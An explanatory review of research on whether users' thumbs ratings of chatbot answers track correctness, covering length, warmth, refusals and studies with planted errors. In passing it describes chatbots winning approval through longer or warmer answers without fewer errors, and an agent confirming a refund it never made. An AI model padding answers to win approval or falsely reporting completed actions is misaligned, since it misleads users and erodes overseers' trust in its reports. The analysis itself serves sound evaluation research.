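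The adjusted scores reflect everything voters liked about a model apart from the four features. They don't measure accuracy, because nobody checked whether the answers in these votes were correct. LMSYS also warns that the analysis is observational. A model that explains its reasoning step by step, for example, may give answers that are both longer and better, and the regression would credit some of that quality to length.

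In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of the explanations that accompanied AI answers. They showed 179 people answers from three models, including GPT-3.5, to multiple-choice and trivia questions. Each answer came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words) or only a statement of how sure the model was. Different participants saw the same question with different explanations, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

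Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is random guessing. This was moderate statistical evidence of no real difference. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and they estimated accuracy rather than giving thumbs ratings. But if confidence leads to approval, a chatbot could raise its approval rate by giving longer explanations, without making fewer mistakes.

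*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. When evaluators scored qualities such as accuracy separately instead of giving one overall verdict, language models became better at judging accuracy, but crowd workers' judgments did not improve significantly. Adding an "Is it accurate?" button next to the thumbs may therefore not be enough to make users notice mistakes.

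Researchers should also record how long each answer took to appear. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes another site where users compare models, adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Longer answers usually take longer to generate, so without this adjustment users' impatience with the wait could look like a dislike of long answers.

### The running example, split by length

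Suppose the researchers divide the 900 answers into short and long ones, using a cutoff they chose before seeing the ratings:

| | Correct answers: up / total | Share up | Incorrect answers: up / total | Share up | Difference in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 360 / 480 | 75% | 33 / 60 | 55% | 20 points |
| Long | 216 / 240 | 90% | 102 / 120 | 85% | 5 points |
| All | 576 / 720 | 80% | 135 / 180 | 75% | 5 points |

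Length is a confounder because users prefer long answers to short ones, and two-thirds of the incorrect answers are long, compared with one-third of the correct ones. If approval had depended only on length, it would have been about 5 points higher for incorrect answers than for correct ones. The preference for length therefore hides much of users' preference for correct answers.

To adjust for length, researchers can average the two differences, weighting each by its share of all the answers. Short answers make up 60% of the total and long ones 40%:

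0.60 × 20 + 0.40 × 5 = 14 points

The 95% interval is about 6 to 22 points, which excludes zero, unlike the interval of −2 to 12 for the raw difference. Researchers who reported only the raw difference could have concluded that users barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, when they do so fairly well among short answers.

The choice of weights depends on what the researchers want to know. Suppose the company wants to estimate how much approval would rise if it corrected all 180 mistakes without changing any answer's length. One-third of those mistakes are in short answers, so short answers would get a weight of one-third and long answers two-thirds, and the estimated gain would be 10 points. Both calculations assume that nothing else, such as question difficulty, explains the remaining differences.

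A regression can make the same adjustment without dividing answers into two groups:

log odds of a thumbs up = baseline + effect of a correct answer + effect of length

This is useful because "long" answers can still vary a lot in length. But the simplest form of the equation assumes that correctness multiplies the odds of a thumbs up by the same amount at every length. For the table above, it would give an odds ratio of about 2.0, while the actual ratios are 2.5 for short answers and 1.6 for long ones. Adding a term for the combination of correctness and length lets the odds ratio vary with length.

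Users may notice errors more easily in short answers, where there is less text to hide them, but showing this with confidence would require more incorrect answers. Only 60 of the short answers are incorrect, and the interval for the difference between 20 points and 5 points just includes zero.

### When adjusting for length misleads

Adjusting for length does not always help, because correctness can affect length. Suppose people ask another chatbot for instructions, such as how to reset a router, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes every necessary step. Correct answers then tend to be longer, with 80% of them long, compared with 30% of incorrect ones. Users approve of 90% of long answers and 70% of short ones, whether or not a step is missing.

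Overall approval would be 86% for correct answers and 76% for incorrect ones. Adjusting for length would remove this 10-point difference entirely, because correct and incorrect answers of the same length have the same approval rate. But the extra length is part of what makes these answers correct. Length is a mediator here, a step on the path from cause to effect, so adjusting for it removes the part of the effect of correctness that operates through length.

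The adjusted figure of zero is still useful because it suggests that a padded answer with a missing step would please users as much as a complete one. But it would be wrong to report it as proof that ratings are unrelated to correctness, because this chatbot's answers are more likely to be correct when they get a thumbs up.

Researchers can't tell from the data alone whether length is a confounder or a mediator. If long answers contain more errors because they make more claims, or because the chatbot writes more about difficult questions, length is a confounder and researchers should adjust for it. If correct answers are longer because they are complete, length is a mediator and researchers should not adjust for it. Both can be true of the same chatbot. If the checkers who label each claim also record how many of the necessary facts an answer includes and how many words it uses per claim,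 researchers can adjust for padding without adjusting for completeness.

Some evaluations remove the effect of length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) revised a test in which a language model acts as judge, comparing other models' answers with those of a baseline model. The revised version estimates which answer the judge would prefer if both were the same length, partly to stop developers from raising their scores by making their models wordier. The change raised the test's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is based on human votes, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the test measures correctness any better.

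A company that wants to use thumbs ratings only to predict correctness should start with the raw difference, because users' ratings of its real answers already include any effect of length. It can then improve the prediction by also using length. In the running example, 92% of short answers with a thumbs up are correct, compared with 82% of short answers with a thumbs down. For long answers, the figures are 68% and 57%. A short answer with a thumbs down is therefore more likely to be correct than a long answer with a thumbs up.

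### Warmth, emoji and humour

A program can count emoji and exclamation marks, but measuring tone requires judgment. An early study, LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), examined why Meta's Llama 3 did so well in Chatbot Arena against five top-ranked models. LMSYS coded an answer as excited if it contained an exclamation mark, and used GPT-3.5 to score how positive, friendly and conversational it was from 1 to 5. Llama 3's answers were friendlier and more conversational than the other models', especially in the comparisons it won. But Llama 3 tended to win on creative writing and lose on mathematics and programming. A friendly tone may be more common in answers to creative requests, so researchers need to compare tone within the same type of request.

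LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, added emoji and tone to the earlier analysis of length and formatting. A language model sorted answers into five categories from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the effect of tone was small after adjusting for the other features. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emoji was practically zero, at −0.004.

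Tone coded this way can be related to correctness. One of the researchers' examples of a "very negative" answer is a reply to someone who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The reply said this had never happened and called the question nonsense. It was correct, and it had to contradict the user to be correct. Adjusting for tone in such cases would remove some of the effect of correctness, as adjusting for length can. Coders should therefore record rudeness and disagreement with the user separately.

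Two experiments in 2026 directly varied the tone of AI answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right on half of them. The researchers generated neutral answers, then had a model rewrite them in a warm style with emoji, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". Each participant saw one style throughout and could search the web.

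Participants who saw the warm style had about twice the odds of accepting the chatbot's incorrect answers (p = 0.03). Their estimated odds of accepting correct answers were 1.9 times as high, though this effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The researchers conclude that warmth increases reliance on wrong answers, but the results fit a simpler explanation, that warmth makes people more likely to accept any answer. If warmth raised approval of correct and incorrect answers equally, it would not make ratings worse at separating the two, unless the chatbot was warmer when it was wrong.

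In the other experiment, which McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people try what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Participants found its false claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, more credible when it was more conversational. Because no group received true information, the study can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false or just more trusting in general.

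Neither experiment collected thumbs ratings, and people may accept an answer without liking it. The title of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the study whose LLM judge agreed well with human labels, gives some reason to expect tone and accuracy to be connected in real products. If a company compares a warm version of its chatbot with a neutral one, the warm version could make more errors and still get more approval.

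There is much less evidence on humour. None of these studies coded whether an answer contained a joke, and emoji or a cheerful tone are poor substitutes, since a dry joke may have neither. The nearest thing to a finding is a guess in Arena's *Sentiment Control*, another version of the study of tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and the researchers suggest this was because some users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them. They did not report the number of such requests.

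To study humour, two coders could record whether the user asked for something funny and whether the answer attempts a joke. They should not use the user's next message to decide whether the joke worked, because "haha, great" is itself a kind of rating. Jokes could raise or lower thumbs ratings. A joke may make a quiz answer more enjoyable, but annoy someone who has asked about a tax bill or a lump in their neck.

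### Refusals and "I don't know"

Users often dislike refusals, but how much depends on why the chatbot refuses and how it explains the refusal. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, classified the answers in nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. He separated refusals for ethical reasons from those for technical ones, such as not having current information, and both from disclaimers, where the model states a limitation but still attempts the task. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted 88% of its test cases correctly.

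| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |

Answers with ethical disclaimers did about as well as normal answers, so users seem to mind an ethical warning much less than a refusal. Searching for phrases such as "as an AI" would therefore be a poor way to detect refusals, because it would also pick up many answers that users liked.

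Refusals did better when the request was clearly sensitive, for example because it involved something illegal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), by contrast, found that the user's motive explained almost none of the variation in how ethically appropriate 480 people found responses to potentially harmful requests. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22%. Giving general information without the dangerous details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A request's sensitivity is different from the user's motive, since an innocent person can ask about a sensitive topic. Together, the studies suggest that a thumbs down on a refusal is weak evidence that the refusal was wrongful. Coders should use the policy to judge whether it was, and also record whether the chatbot offered a partial answer.

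A more basic problem with comparing refusals and normal answers is that models tend to refuse different requests from those they answer. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) reduces this problem by using the randomness in chatbots' output. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so comparing the two comes close to a randomized experiment. The paper applies this method to requests with some sign of risky content in existing logs of 15 models. The logs are mostly from 2023 and later.

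Kireyev measured whether the user sent another message after the first answer. He had enough data for 13 combinations of model and data set. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-3.5-turbo the estimated effect was positive but very uncertain, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users who tried the refused request again. A user who sends another message isn't necessarily satisfied, because the same refusal could lead one user to leave and another to argue.

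People can also prefer a false answer to an admission of ignorance. In one experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), 71 people each compared five pairs of ChatGPT responses about recent events. The instructions explained that one response in each pair admitted it might not know the answer and the other gave false information. Participants still chose the false response about 70% of the time. In a second experiment, 80 people also had to judge afterwards whether a sentence was true, and they chose the false response 68% of the time.

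These figures are less reliable than they look. The paper's breakdown by gender gives the first experiment's results the other way round, with 70% choosing the admission of ignorance. In the second experiment, the preference for falsehood came almost entirely from people with a bachelor's degree, who chose it 76% of the time, compared with 16% for those in the graduate-school category. This gap suggests that the overall result depends heavily on who took part. Participants also said accuracy mattered more to them than confidence, and they had no real need for the answers.

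Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, ran a larger and better controlled comparison. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generate true and false answers to the same 36 questions about subjects such as health and law, and verified that each answer was true or false as intended. Each of the 599 participants saw responses to 18 of the questions, and for some participants two or four of those responses were refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction was about 0.75 points higher for true answers than for false ones, and about 1.9 points higher for true and false answers combined than for refusals. So people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones.

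An unexplained refusal scored about 1.2 out of 5. When the chatbot refused twice and gave a reason, such as having found conflicting information, the score rose to 1.9. With four refusals, giving a reason made no significant difference. Researchers should therefore record whether a refusal includes an explanation and how many refusals the user has already received.

Participants' overall evaluation of the chatbot did not differ significantly between those who received refusals and those who did not. A thumbs rating for a single answer may therefore show dissatisfaction with a refusal that would not appear in a rating of the whole conversation. Participants rated satisfaction and accuracy side by side, which may have made them pay more attention to errors than a user who gives only a thumbs rating.

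### How refusals can change the result

The 900 answers in the running example came from 1,000 questions. Suppose the other 100 responses were all wrongful refusals, and users gave 20 of them a thumbs up. Whether the researchers leave these out, count them as incorrect because the user got no answer, or count them as correct because they contain nothing false has a large effect on the result:

| How researchers count the refusals | Correct: up / down | Incorrect: up / down | Difference in approval | Phi |
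|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 576 / 144 | 135 / 45 | 5 points | 0.05 |
| As incorrect | 576 / 144 | 155 / 125 | 25 points | 0.25 |
| As correct | 596 / 224 | 135 / 45 | −2 points | −0.02 |

Counting refusals as incorrect makes phi five times as large because users dislike being refused, not because they are any better at recognizing false statements. Counting refusals as correct makes it look as if users slightly prefer errors. The choice matters this much because users approve of only 20% of refusals, compared with 75% of incorrect answers.

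Refusals therefore need their own category. The clearest report gives separate approval rates of 80% for correct answers, 75% for incorrect ones and 20% for wrongful refusals.

The three rates also show how a dashboard could mislead a company. Overall approval is 73% with refusals included. Suppose the company made the chatbot answer the 100 questions it had refused, and it got them all wrong. If users rated these answers like its other wrong answers, overall approval would rise to 79%, while the number of false answers would increase from 180 to 280.

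### Rewriting the same answer in several styles

A stronger way to separate correctness from style is to extend the planted-error experiment to vary both. Researchers rewrite the correct and incorrect answers to each question in every combination of short or long and neutral or warm, which gives eight versions per question. Each participant sees one randomly chosen version of the answer to each question and gives it a thumbs up or down.

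Because each participant sees a randomly chosen version, correct and incorrect answers are equally long and equally warm on average. The researchers therefore don't need to decide whether length is a confounder or a mediator. They can measure the effect of an error by comparing average approval of correct and incorrect versions, and the effect of length by comparing short and long versions.

The experiment can also show whether style hides errors. Suppose users approve of 75% of correct and 60% of incorrect answers in a neutral style. If warmth raises these figures to 85% and 70%, the difference is still 15 points, so users like warmth but are just as sensitive to errors. If it raises them to 85% and 80%, the difference falls to 5 points, so warmth has made users less sensitive to errors. Yazan and colleagues designed their experiment to vary both correctness and warmth in this way, but they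 measured agreement rather than approval and had too few participants to tell these possibilities apart.

Detecting a change in the effect of an error between two styles takes about four times as many ratings as detecting an average effect of the same size, if answers are divided equally among the versions. For example, a study could detect a 10-point difference between correct and incorrect answers with about 580 ratings, but would need around 2,300 to detect a 10-point change in that difference between neutral and warm styles.

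The rewriting has to change an answer's style without changing its claims, which is difficult for length. If the long version adds reasons or examples, the comparison tests extra content as well as extra words, as it did with Steyvers and colleagues' explanations. If the long version only repeats itself, it may be more tedious than a real chatbot's long answers. Checkers should label every version again after rewriting, because a model asked to make an answer friendlier may soften a warning or drop a detail.

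Researchers should also test whether participants notice the change in style. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the warm chatbot warmer than the neutral one, at 5.7 versus 4.8 out of 7. Because even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm, the experiment may have underestimated the effect of warmth compared with an impersonal style. The warm version also combined emoji, compliments and an offer of further help, so the researchers would have had to test these separately to find out which mattered. Humour could be tested the same way, by adding one joke to an otherwise identical answer.

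Where researchers cannot run an experiment, they might use Kireyev's method. He suggests it could also work for features such as length and formatting, which vary between a model's answers to nearly identical prompts. In principle, researchers could use it for correctness too, by comparing the ratings of right and wrong answers that a model gave to the same question. This would control for differences between questions, but the wrong answers might still be longer or more confident than the right ones, and users would still choose which answers to rate.

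The results of a rewriting experiment may differ from a product's own ratings, even if participants behave exactly like its users. If half the versions of each answer were short and half long, the running example would give an average difference of 12.5 points, compared with 5 in the logs. The experiment would measure how users react to errors in answers of equal length, while the figure in the logs also reflects the fact that this chatbot's incorrect answers are mostly long. To predict the logged figure from the experiment, researchers have to weight each version by how often the chatbot produces correct and incorrect answers in that style.

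## What studies have found when the correct answer was known

Several studies have collected people's ratings of AI answers and separately checked whether the answers were correct. None recorded thumbs clicks from people using a chatbot for their own purposes, and most used scales with four to seven points, so their results apply only indirectly to thumbs ratings. People clearly preferred correct answers in some studies and showed almost no preference in others.

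### Likes and dislikes for true and false answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, ran the experiment that most resembles thumbs rating. They showed 419 adults in the United States questions and answers that looked like ChatGPT conversations. Participants could click buttons to like, dislike or share each answer, or click nothing.

GPT-3.5 wrote three versions of the answer to each question. For Napoleon's height, the true version gave 5 feet 6.5 inches, the slightly false one 5 feet 4 inches and the badly false one 7 feet 2 inches. The researchers checked the true versions against other sources. Each participant saw 18 questions, six with each kind of answer:

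| Version of the answer | Liked | Disliked | Likes as a share of likes and dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 71% | 10% | 87% |
| Slightly false | 52% | 28% | 65% |
| Badly false | 34% | 48% | 42% |

The last column leaves out answers that received neither a like nor a dislike, as a company's approval rate would. By this measure, approval differed by about 22 points between true and slightly false answers, and by about 45 points between true and badly false ones.

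Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, all its mistakes resemble the slightly false answers, and its users click as these participants did. About 85% of its answers with a thumbs up would be correct, compared with 60% of those with a thumbs down. Although most thumbs down would still go to correct answers, these ratings would be much more informative than those in the running example of 900 answers, where the figures were 81% and 76%.

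Ordinary users might not do as well as these participants. The researchers also asked how accurate each answer was, which probably made participants think more about truth, even though the buttons came first. The false answers may have been easier to spot than a chatbot's real mistakes. For the slightly false versions, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to change minor details or add "an exciting twist", and one of their examples contains the word "surprisingly". Some participants may have disliked the exaggerated style rather than the error.

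Participants liked or disliked about 80% of the answers, whereas users of real products rarely rate answers. The experiment therefore shows what people think of true and false answers, but not which of those opinions they would submit as ratings in a real product.

About half the participants saw a warning, modelled on ChatGPT's, that each answer might contain inaccurate information. The warning raised dislikes of slightly false answers from 25% to 30% and of badly false ones from 44% to 52%, while dislikes of true answers stayed at 10%. Likes for false answers fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. The difference in approval between true and slightly false answers was about 19 points without the warning and 26 with it. A company that adds or removes such a warning could therefore change how well its ratings track correctness without changing the chatbot.

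### Perceived and actual correctness

People can be much more satisfied with answers they believe are correct without being more satisfied with answers that are correct. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), Łajewska, Balog and colleagues asked 96 crowd workers to rate answers to ten questions. One question was about planning a trip that combined hiking with wineries famous for Malbec. The correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina, and the incorrect one recommended Penedès in Spain, which does not produce Malbec.

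Each worker saw one version of the answer to each question and rated how correct and how satisfying it was on four-point scales. The satisfaction rating is fairly close to a thumbs rating, but a company would have to decide which of the four points counted as a thumbs up.

Workers' satisfaction had a correlation of 0.63 with the correctness they perceived. But the planted errors had no statistically significant effect on satisfaction (p = 0.31). The paper's text also reports no significant effect on perceived correctness, but its table of results gives a p-value of 0.014, which would be significant. Workers may have noticed some of the errors without becoming clearly less satisfied.

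For ratings to track correctness, people have to recognize whether an answer is correct, and that judgment has to influence the rating. Suppose errors affect satisfaction only by making an answer seem less correct, and both relationships are linear. The correlation between actual correctness and satisfaction is then the product of the two separate correlations. If perceived correctness had a correlation of only 0.1 with actual correctness, the result would be:

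0.1 × 0.63 ≈ 0.06

A company could then learn almost nothing from users' satisfaction about whether its chatbot's answers were true, even though users were much more satisfied with answers they believed.

The figure of 0.63 may also overstate how much perceived correctness affects satisfaction, because satisfaction can also affect perceived correctness. Someone who enjoys a clear, detailed answer may assume it is accurate. Of 185 comments that mentioned qualities such as fluency, detail or logic, 178 came with a high satisfaction rating.

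In Nahar and colleagues' study, participants who judged the badly false answers more accurate also liked more of them, with a correlation of 0.71. Actual correctness cannot explain this, because all of those answers were false. A company that finds a correlation between users' accuracy and satisfaction ratings therefore still does not know whether those users can recognize a correct answer.

Ratings can also fail to track correctness when people know the truth. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, most participants chose a response they knew was false over an admission of ignorance. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) used a design that can help distinguish not caring about errors from failing to recognize them. Participants rated a chatbot after seeing its correct or incorrect answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, then rated it again after learning whether the answer was correct. If ratings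 are similar for correct and incorrect answers at first but differ once the truth is revealed, people care about errors but can't recognize them. If the ratings remain similar, people don't care much whether answers are correct.

The result from Łajewska and colleagues does not show that errors have no effect on satisfaction, because they used only ten questions and did not run an equivalence test. The effect of the errors also varied significantly between questions, so workers may have reacted to some errors but not others. Most satisfaction ratings were 3 or 4 out of 4, which left little room for correct answers to score higher.

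In a second experiment, the same researchers gave 27 workers answers that covered several viewpoints or only one. For example, an answer about how Watergate affected President Nixon's legacy could mention the later recovery of his reputation or describe only the damage. This time, the workers noticed the difference, and it affected their satisfaction. Readers can often tell that an answer is one-sided without knowing the subject, but they need to know something about wine to see that Penedès is the wrong place for Malbec.

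Disagreement between users also limits how closely one person's ratings can track correctness. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants rated how confident they would feel following a chatbot's advice about problems such as digital stalking. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was below 0.4. One person's ratings therefore can't correlate above about 0.6 (the square root of 0.4) with any fixed property of an answer, including its correctness. Averaging several people's ratings of the same answer would raise this limit, but most chatbot answers have only one reader.

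### Students rating feedback on physics and mathematics

Some researchers have studied errors that an AI system made on its own, rather than errors they planted. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (Maus, Kieser and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor built for students preparing for the German Physics Olympiad. Students wrote solutions to physics problems, and GPT-4o commented on them, using instructions that included the main steps of a correct solution. After two rounds of feedback on a problem, students rated from 1 to 5 how much the feedback had helped them and how factually correct it seemed.

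The 38 students gave 64 ratings. Two people with physics training checked the feedback and found it correct in 51 cases, with at least one error in each of the other 13. Some errors were slips in calculation, but others were more serious, such as a wrong physical concept or a claim that a valid solution was wrong.

To count each student only once, the researchers compared ratings for the problem students attempted most often. The average rating for perceived correctness was 4.3 for the 27 students who received correct feedback and 4.0 for the 9 who received incorrect feedback. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

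Nine cases are far too few to show that students could not tell the difference. The standard deviations were 1.0 and 0.9, so the standard error of the difference is:

√(1.0² / 27 + 0.9² / 9) ≈ 0.36

With groups this small, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.1 points. It includes both zero and 0.8 points, the difference in perceived accuracy between true and slightly false answers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, also on a five-point scale. The physics students might therefore have been as good at noticing errors as those participants.

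If one of the nine students had chosen 1 instead of 5, the average for incorrect feedback would have fallen by 0.44 points, more than the observed difference. The study would have needed about 175 ratings of correct feedback and 175 of incorrect feedback to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points. Maus and colleagues warn that the result may reflect a lack of statistical power.

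They also report that only two students mentioned errors in their written comments, which suggests that many errors went unnoticed. But the comments were optional, so a student who saw a mistake could have given a low rating without explaining it. A thumbs rating would probably be closer to the question about whether the feedback had helped, but the researchers did not compare ratings on that question for correct and incorrect feedback.

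A larger experiment, reported in *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), produced clearer evidence that learners notice errors. The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, which all worked on twelve mathematics problems. One group received AI feedback without errors, another received feedback that was wrong half the time, a third received feedback that was always wrong, and the fourth received none.

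Learners who received more incorrect feedback considered it less accurate, especially if they had done well on a test beforehand. However, the study compared groups that saw different amounts of incorrect feedback, so the result is closer to a rating of a whole conversation than of a single answer. A chatbot that is always wrong is also much easier to recognize than one that makes an occasional mistake.

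The researchers also asked how useful the feedback was, which is closer to what a thumbs rating measures. Their published summary contradicts itself on this. It first reports that learners found the feedback most useful when it was always wrong, and later that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. Learners improved after receiving feedback that was always wrong, possibly because noticing the errors made them think harder about the problems. Some could therefore have called the feedback useful while knowing it was wrong.

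### How explanations and sources affect ratings

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations and sources help people recognize errors. The researchers gave 308 adults eight difficult yes-or-no style questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an AI answer to each question, and half of the answers were wrong. Each answer included an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

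Participants rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also either wrote a follow-up question or ticked a statement that they were satisfied and would not ask one. This choice is fairly close to a thumbs rating, but some people may have ticked the statement to avoid writing a question, and others may have asked one out of curiosity.

| What came with the answer | Justification rating: correct / incorrect | Satisfied: correct / incorrect | Difference in satisfaction |
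|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.58 / 2.81 | 28.6% / 34.7% | −6.1 points |
| An explanation | 5.52 / 5.51 | 71.8% / 72.4% | −0.6 points |
| Sources | 4.45 / 3.90 | 65.6% / 52.9% | 12.7 points |
| An explanation and sources | 5.99 / 5.44 | 87.3% / 74.4% | 12.9 points |

Each difference has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 points, so the first two could easily be due to chance. When answers came with sources, people were clearly more satisfied with the correct ones.

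Explanations more than doubled the share of people who were satisfied, for both correct and incorrect answers, but made people no better at telling the two apart. Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern for confidence.

When participants saw only the AI's answer, they gave the same answer as the AI more often when it was wrong (78%) than when it was right (67%). This is largely because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often matched what participants already believed. Users may react the same way when a chatbot repeats a common misconception, but the result probably does not apply to questions on which most people have no opinion.

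Sources helped even though most people did not open them. Participants clicked on a source for only 26% of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. They rated the justification 0.96 points higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones when they clicked, and 0.42 points higher when they did not. But participants chose when to click, so those who were already suspicious may have been more likely to do so.

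When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source still gave the correct answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The sources were all real and mostly accurate, so links that a chatbot made up might help less, or even make a false answer more convincing.

Three of the twelve incorrect explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with incorrect answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. Contradictions made people more careful, but most still accepted an answer they could have rejected without knowing anything about the subject. With only three such explanations, other differences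 between the questions may explain part of the gap.

### Programmers and early ChatGPT

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), an early study of ChatGPT, gives some evidence that people with the right skills and tools can judge correctness. Twelve people with programming experience, most of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They had 20 minutes to rate as many pairs as they could. They could run the code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT.

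On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the human answers 4.41 for correctness on average and ChatGPT's 3.21. They also rated the human answers more useful, at 4.21 compared with 3.42. Usefulness is closer to what a thumbs rating measures, so this suggests that programmers who test their answers might give more thumbs up to correct ones.

These averages are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers compared human answers with ChatGPT's rather than correct answers with incorrect ones, and three of the eight ChatGPT answers were correct. Participants could tell which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, and some may have rated it lower because of ChatGPT's reputation. The averages come from only 56 pairs of ratings by 12 people.

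Participants also failed to recognize 39% of the incorrect answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in 35% of comparisons, and ChatGPT's answer was wrong in 77% of those cases. Since five of its eight answers (63%) were wrong, participants do not seem to have been less likely to choose ChatGPT when it made a mistake. But the numbers are small, and most participants did not complete all eight questions.

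The researchers used the free version of ChatGPT from 2023, based on GPT-3.5, and found errors in 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions. That error rate does not apply to current chatbots, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but the participants' reasons for missing errors may still apply. Seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable answers had led them to believe it was right, and six blamed their own lack of expertise.

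### Experiments from 2026

Newer experiments also give mixed results. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated conversations in which AI agents handled customer-service tasks for simulated customers. A separate check that did not use a language model determined whether the agent had completed each task. Agents failed in 57.5% of the conversations that the raters found satisfactory (at least 5 out of 7), about the same as the failure rate for all the conversations. A high rating therefore gave almost no information about whether the agent had succeeded.

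Leaving out any one of the three raters changed the figure by no more than about 3 points, so the result did not depend on one careless rater. But a failed task is different from a false statement. An agent might politely confirm a refund it never made, and the raters, who saw only the conversation, would have no way to tell. A real customer would eventually notice that the money had not arrived.

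Students in *Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also had trouble recognizing errors. They judged which of several AI models had correctly answered questions about digital logic circuits. On seven questions that every model got wrong, 68% of the students' judgments labelled an incorrect answer correct. Asking which model was right may have encouraged students to pick one even if they had doubts. The figure also doesn't show whether students would have labelled correct answers correct more often, because the models gave none on these questions. The students' judgments would have contained no information about correctness if that rate were also 68%, but quite a lot if it were 95%.

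The strongest evidence from 2026 that satisfaction can track correctness comes from Nahar and colleagues' experiment on refusals, in which participants were more satisfied with true answers than with false ones. However, the researchers told participants beforehand that they would have to rate the accuracy of every answer.

### What helps people notice errors

These studies differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show exactly why people noticed errors in some and missed them in others. But the comparison suggests that expertise, time, sources and the severity of the error all matter.

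The evidence on expertise looks contradictory. In the mathematics experiment by Steinbach and colleagues, learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing incorrect feedback. But Łajewska and colleagues found that familiarity with a topic did not significantly change how planted errors affected ratings, and Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity and missing an error. This may be because Steinbach and colleagues tested people's knowledge, while the other two teams asked people how familiar they were with the topic. People can feel familiar with a subject without knowing the fact that the chatbot got wrong.

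Researchers who want to know whether expertise helps should test people's knowledge instead of asking them about it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) examined how students judged AI answers to mathematics problems, and recruited only students who had passed a test of mathematics and reading.

Even experts need relevant knowledge to recognize a mistake. In the physics study, one student gave the feedback the lowest possible rating because it had rejected a correct solution that used an unusual coordinate system. The student had worked out the solution and could see that the criticism was wrong.

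Extra time helps mainly when people use it to check something. When participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened a source, they spent longer on the question (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1) and were right more often. Kabir and colleagues' participants had several minutes per question and could run the code, yet they still missed many errors, especially when checking an answer meant reading long documentation. Most people probably spend less time than these participants had before clicking a thumb.

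Sources seem to help users judge answers only if the sources are good and users pay attention to their content. Łajewska and colleagues gave some incorrect answers a broken link or a source that did not support them, but found that sources did not significantly affect satisfaction. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on superficial features such as an answer's length, its formality and the number of citations. A long list of references could therefore increase approval of a false answer if users count the references without reading them.

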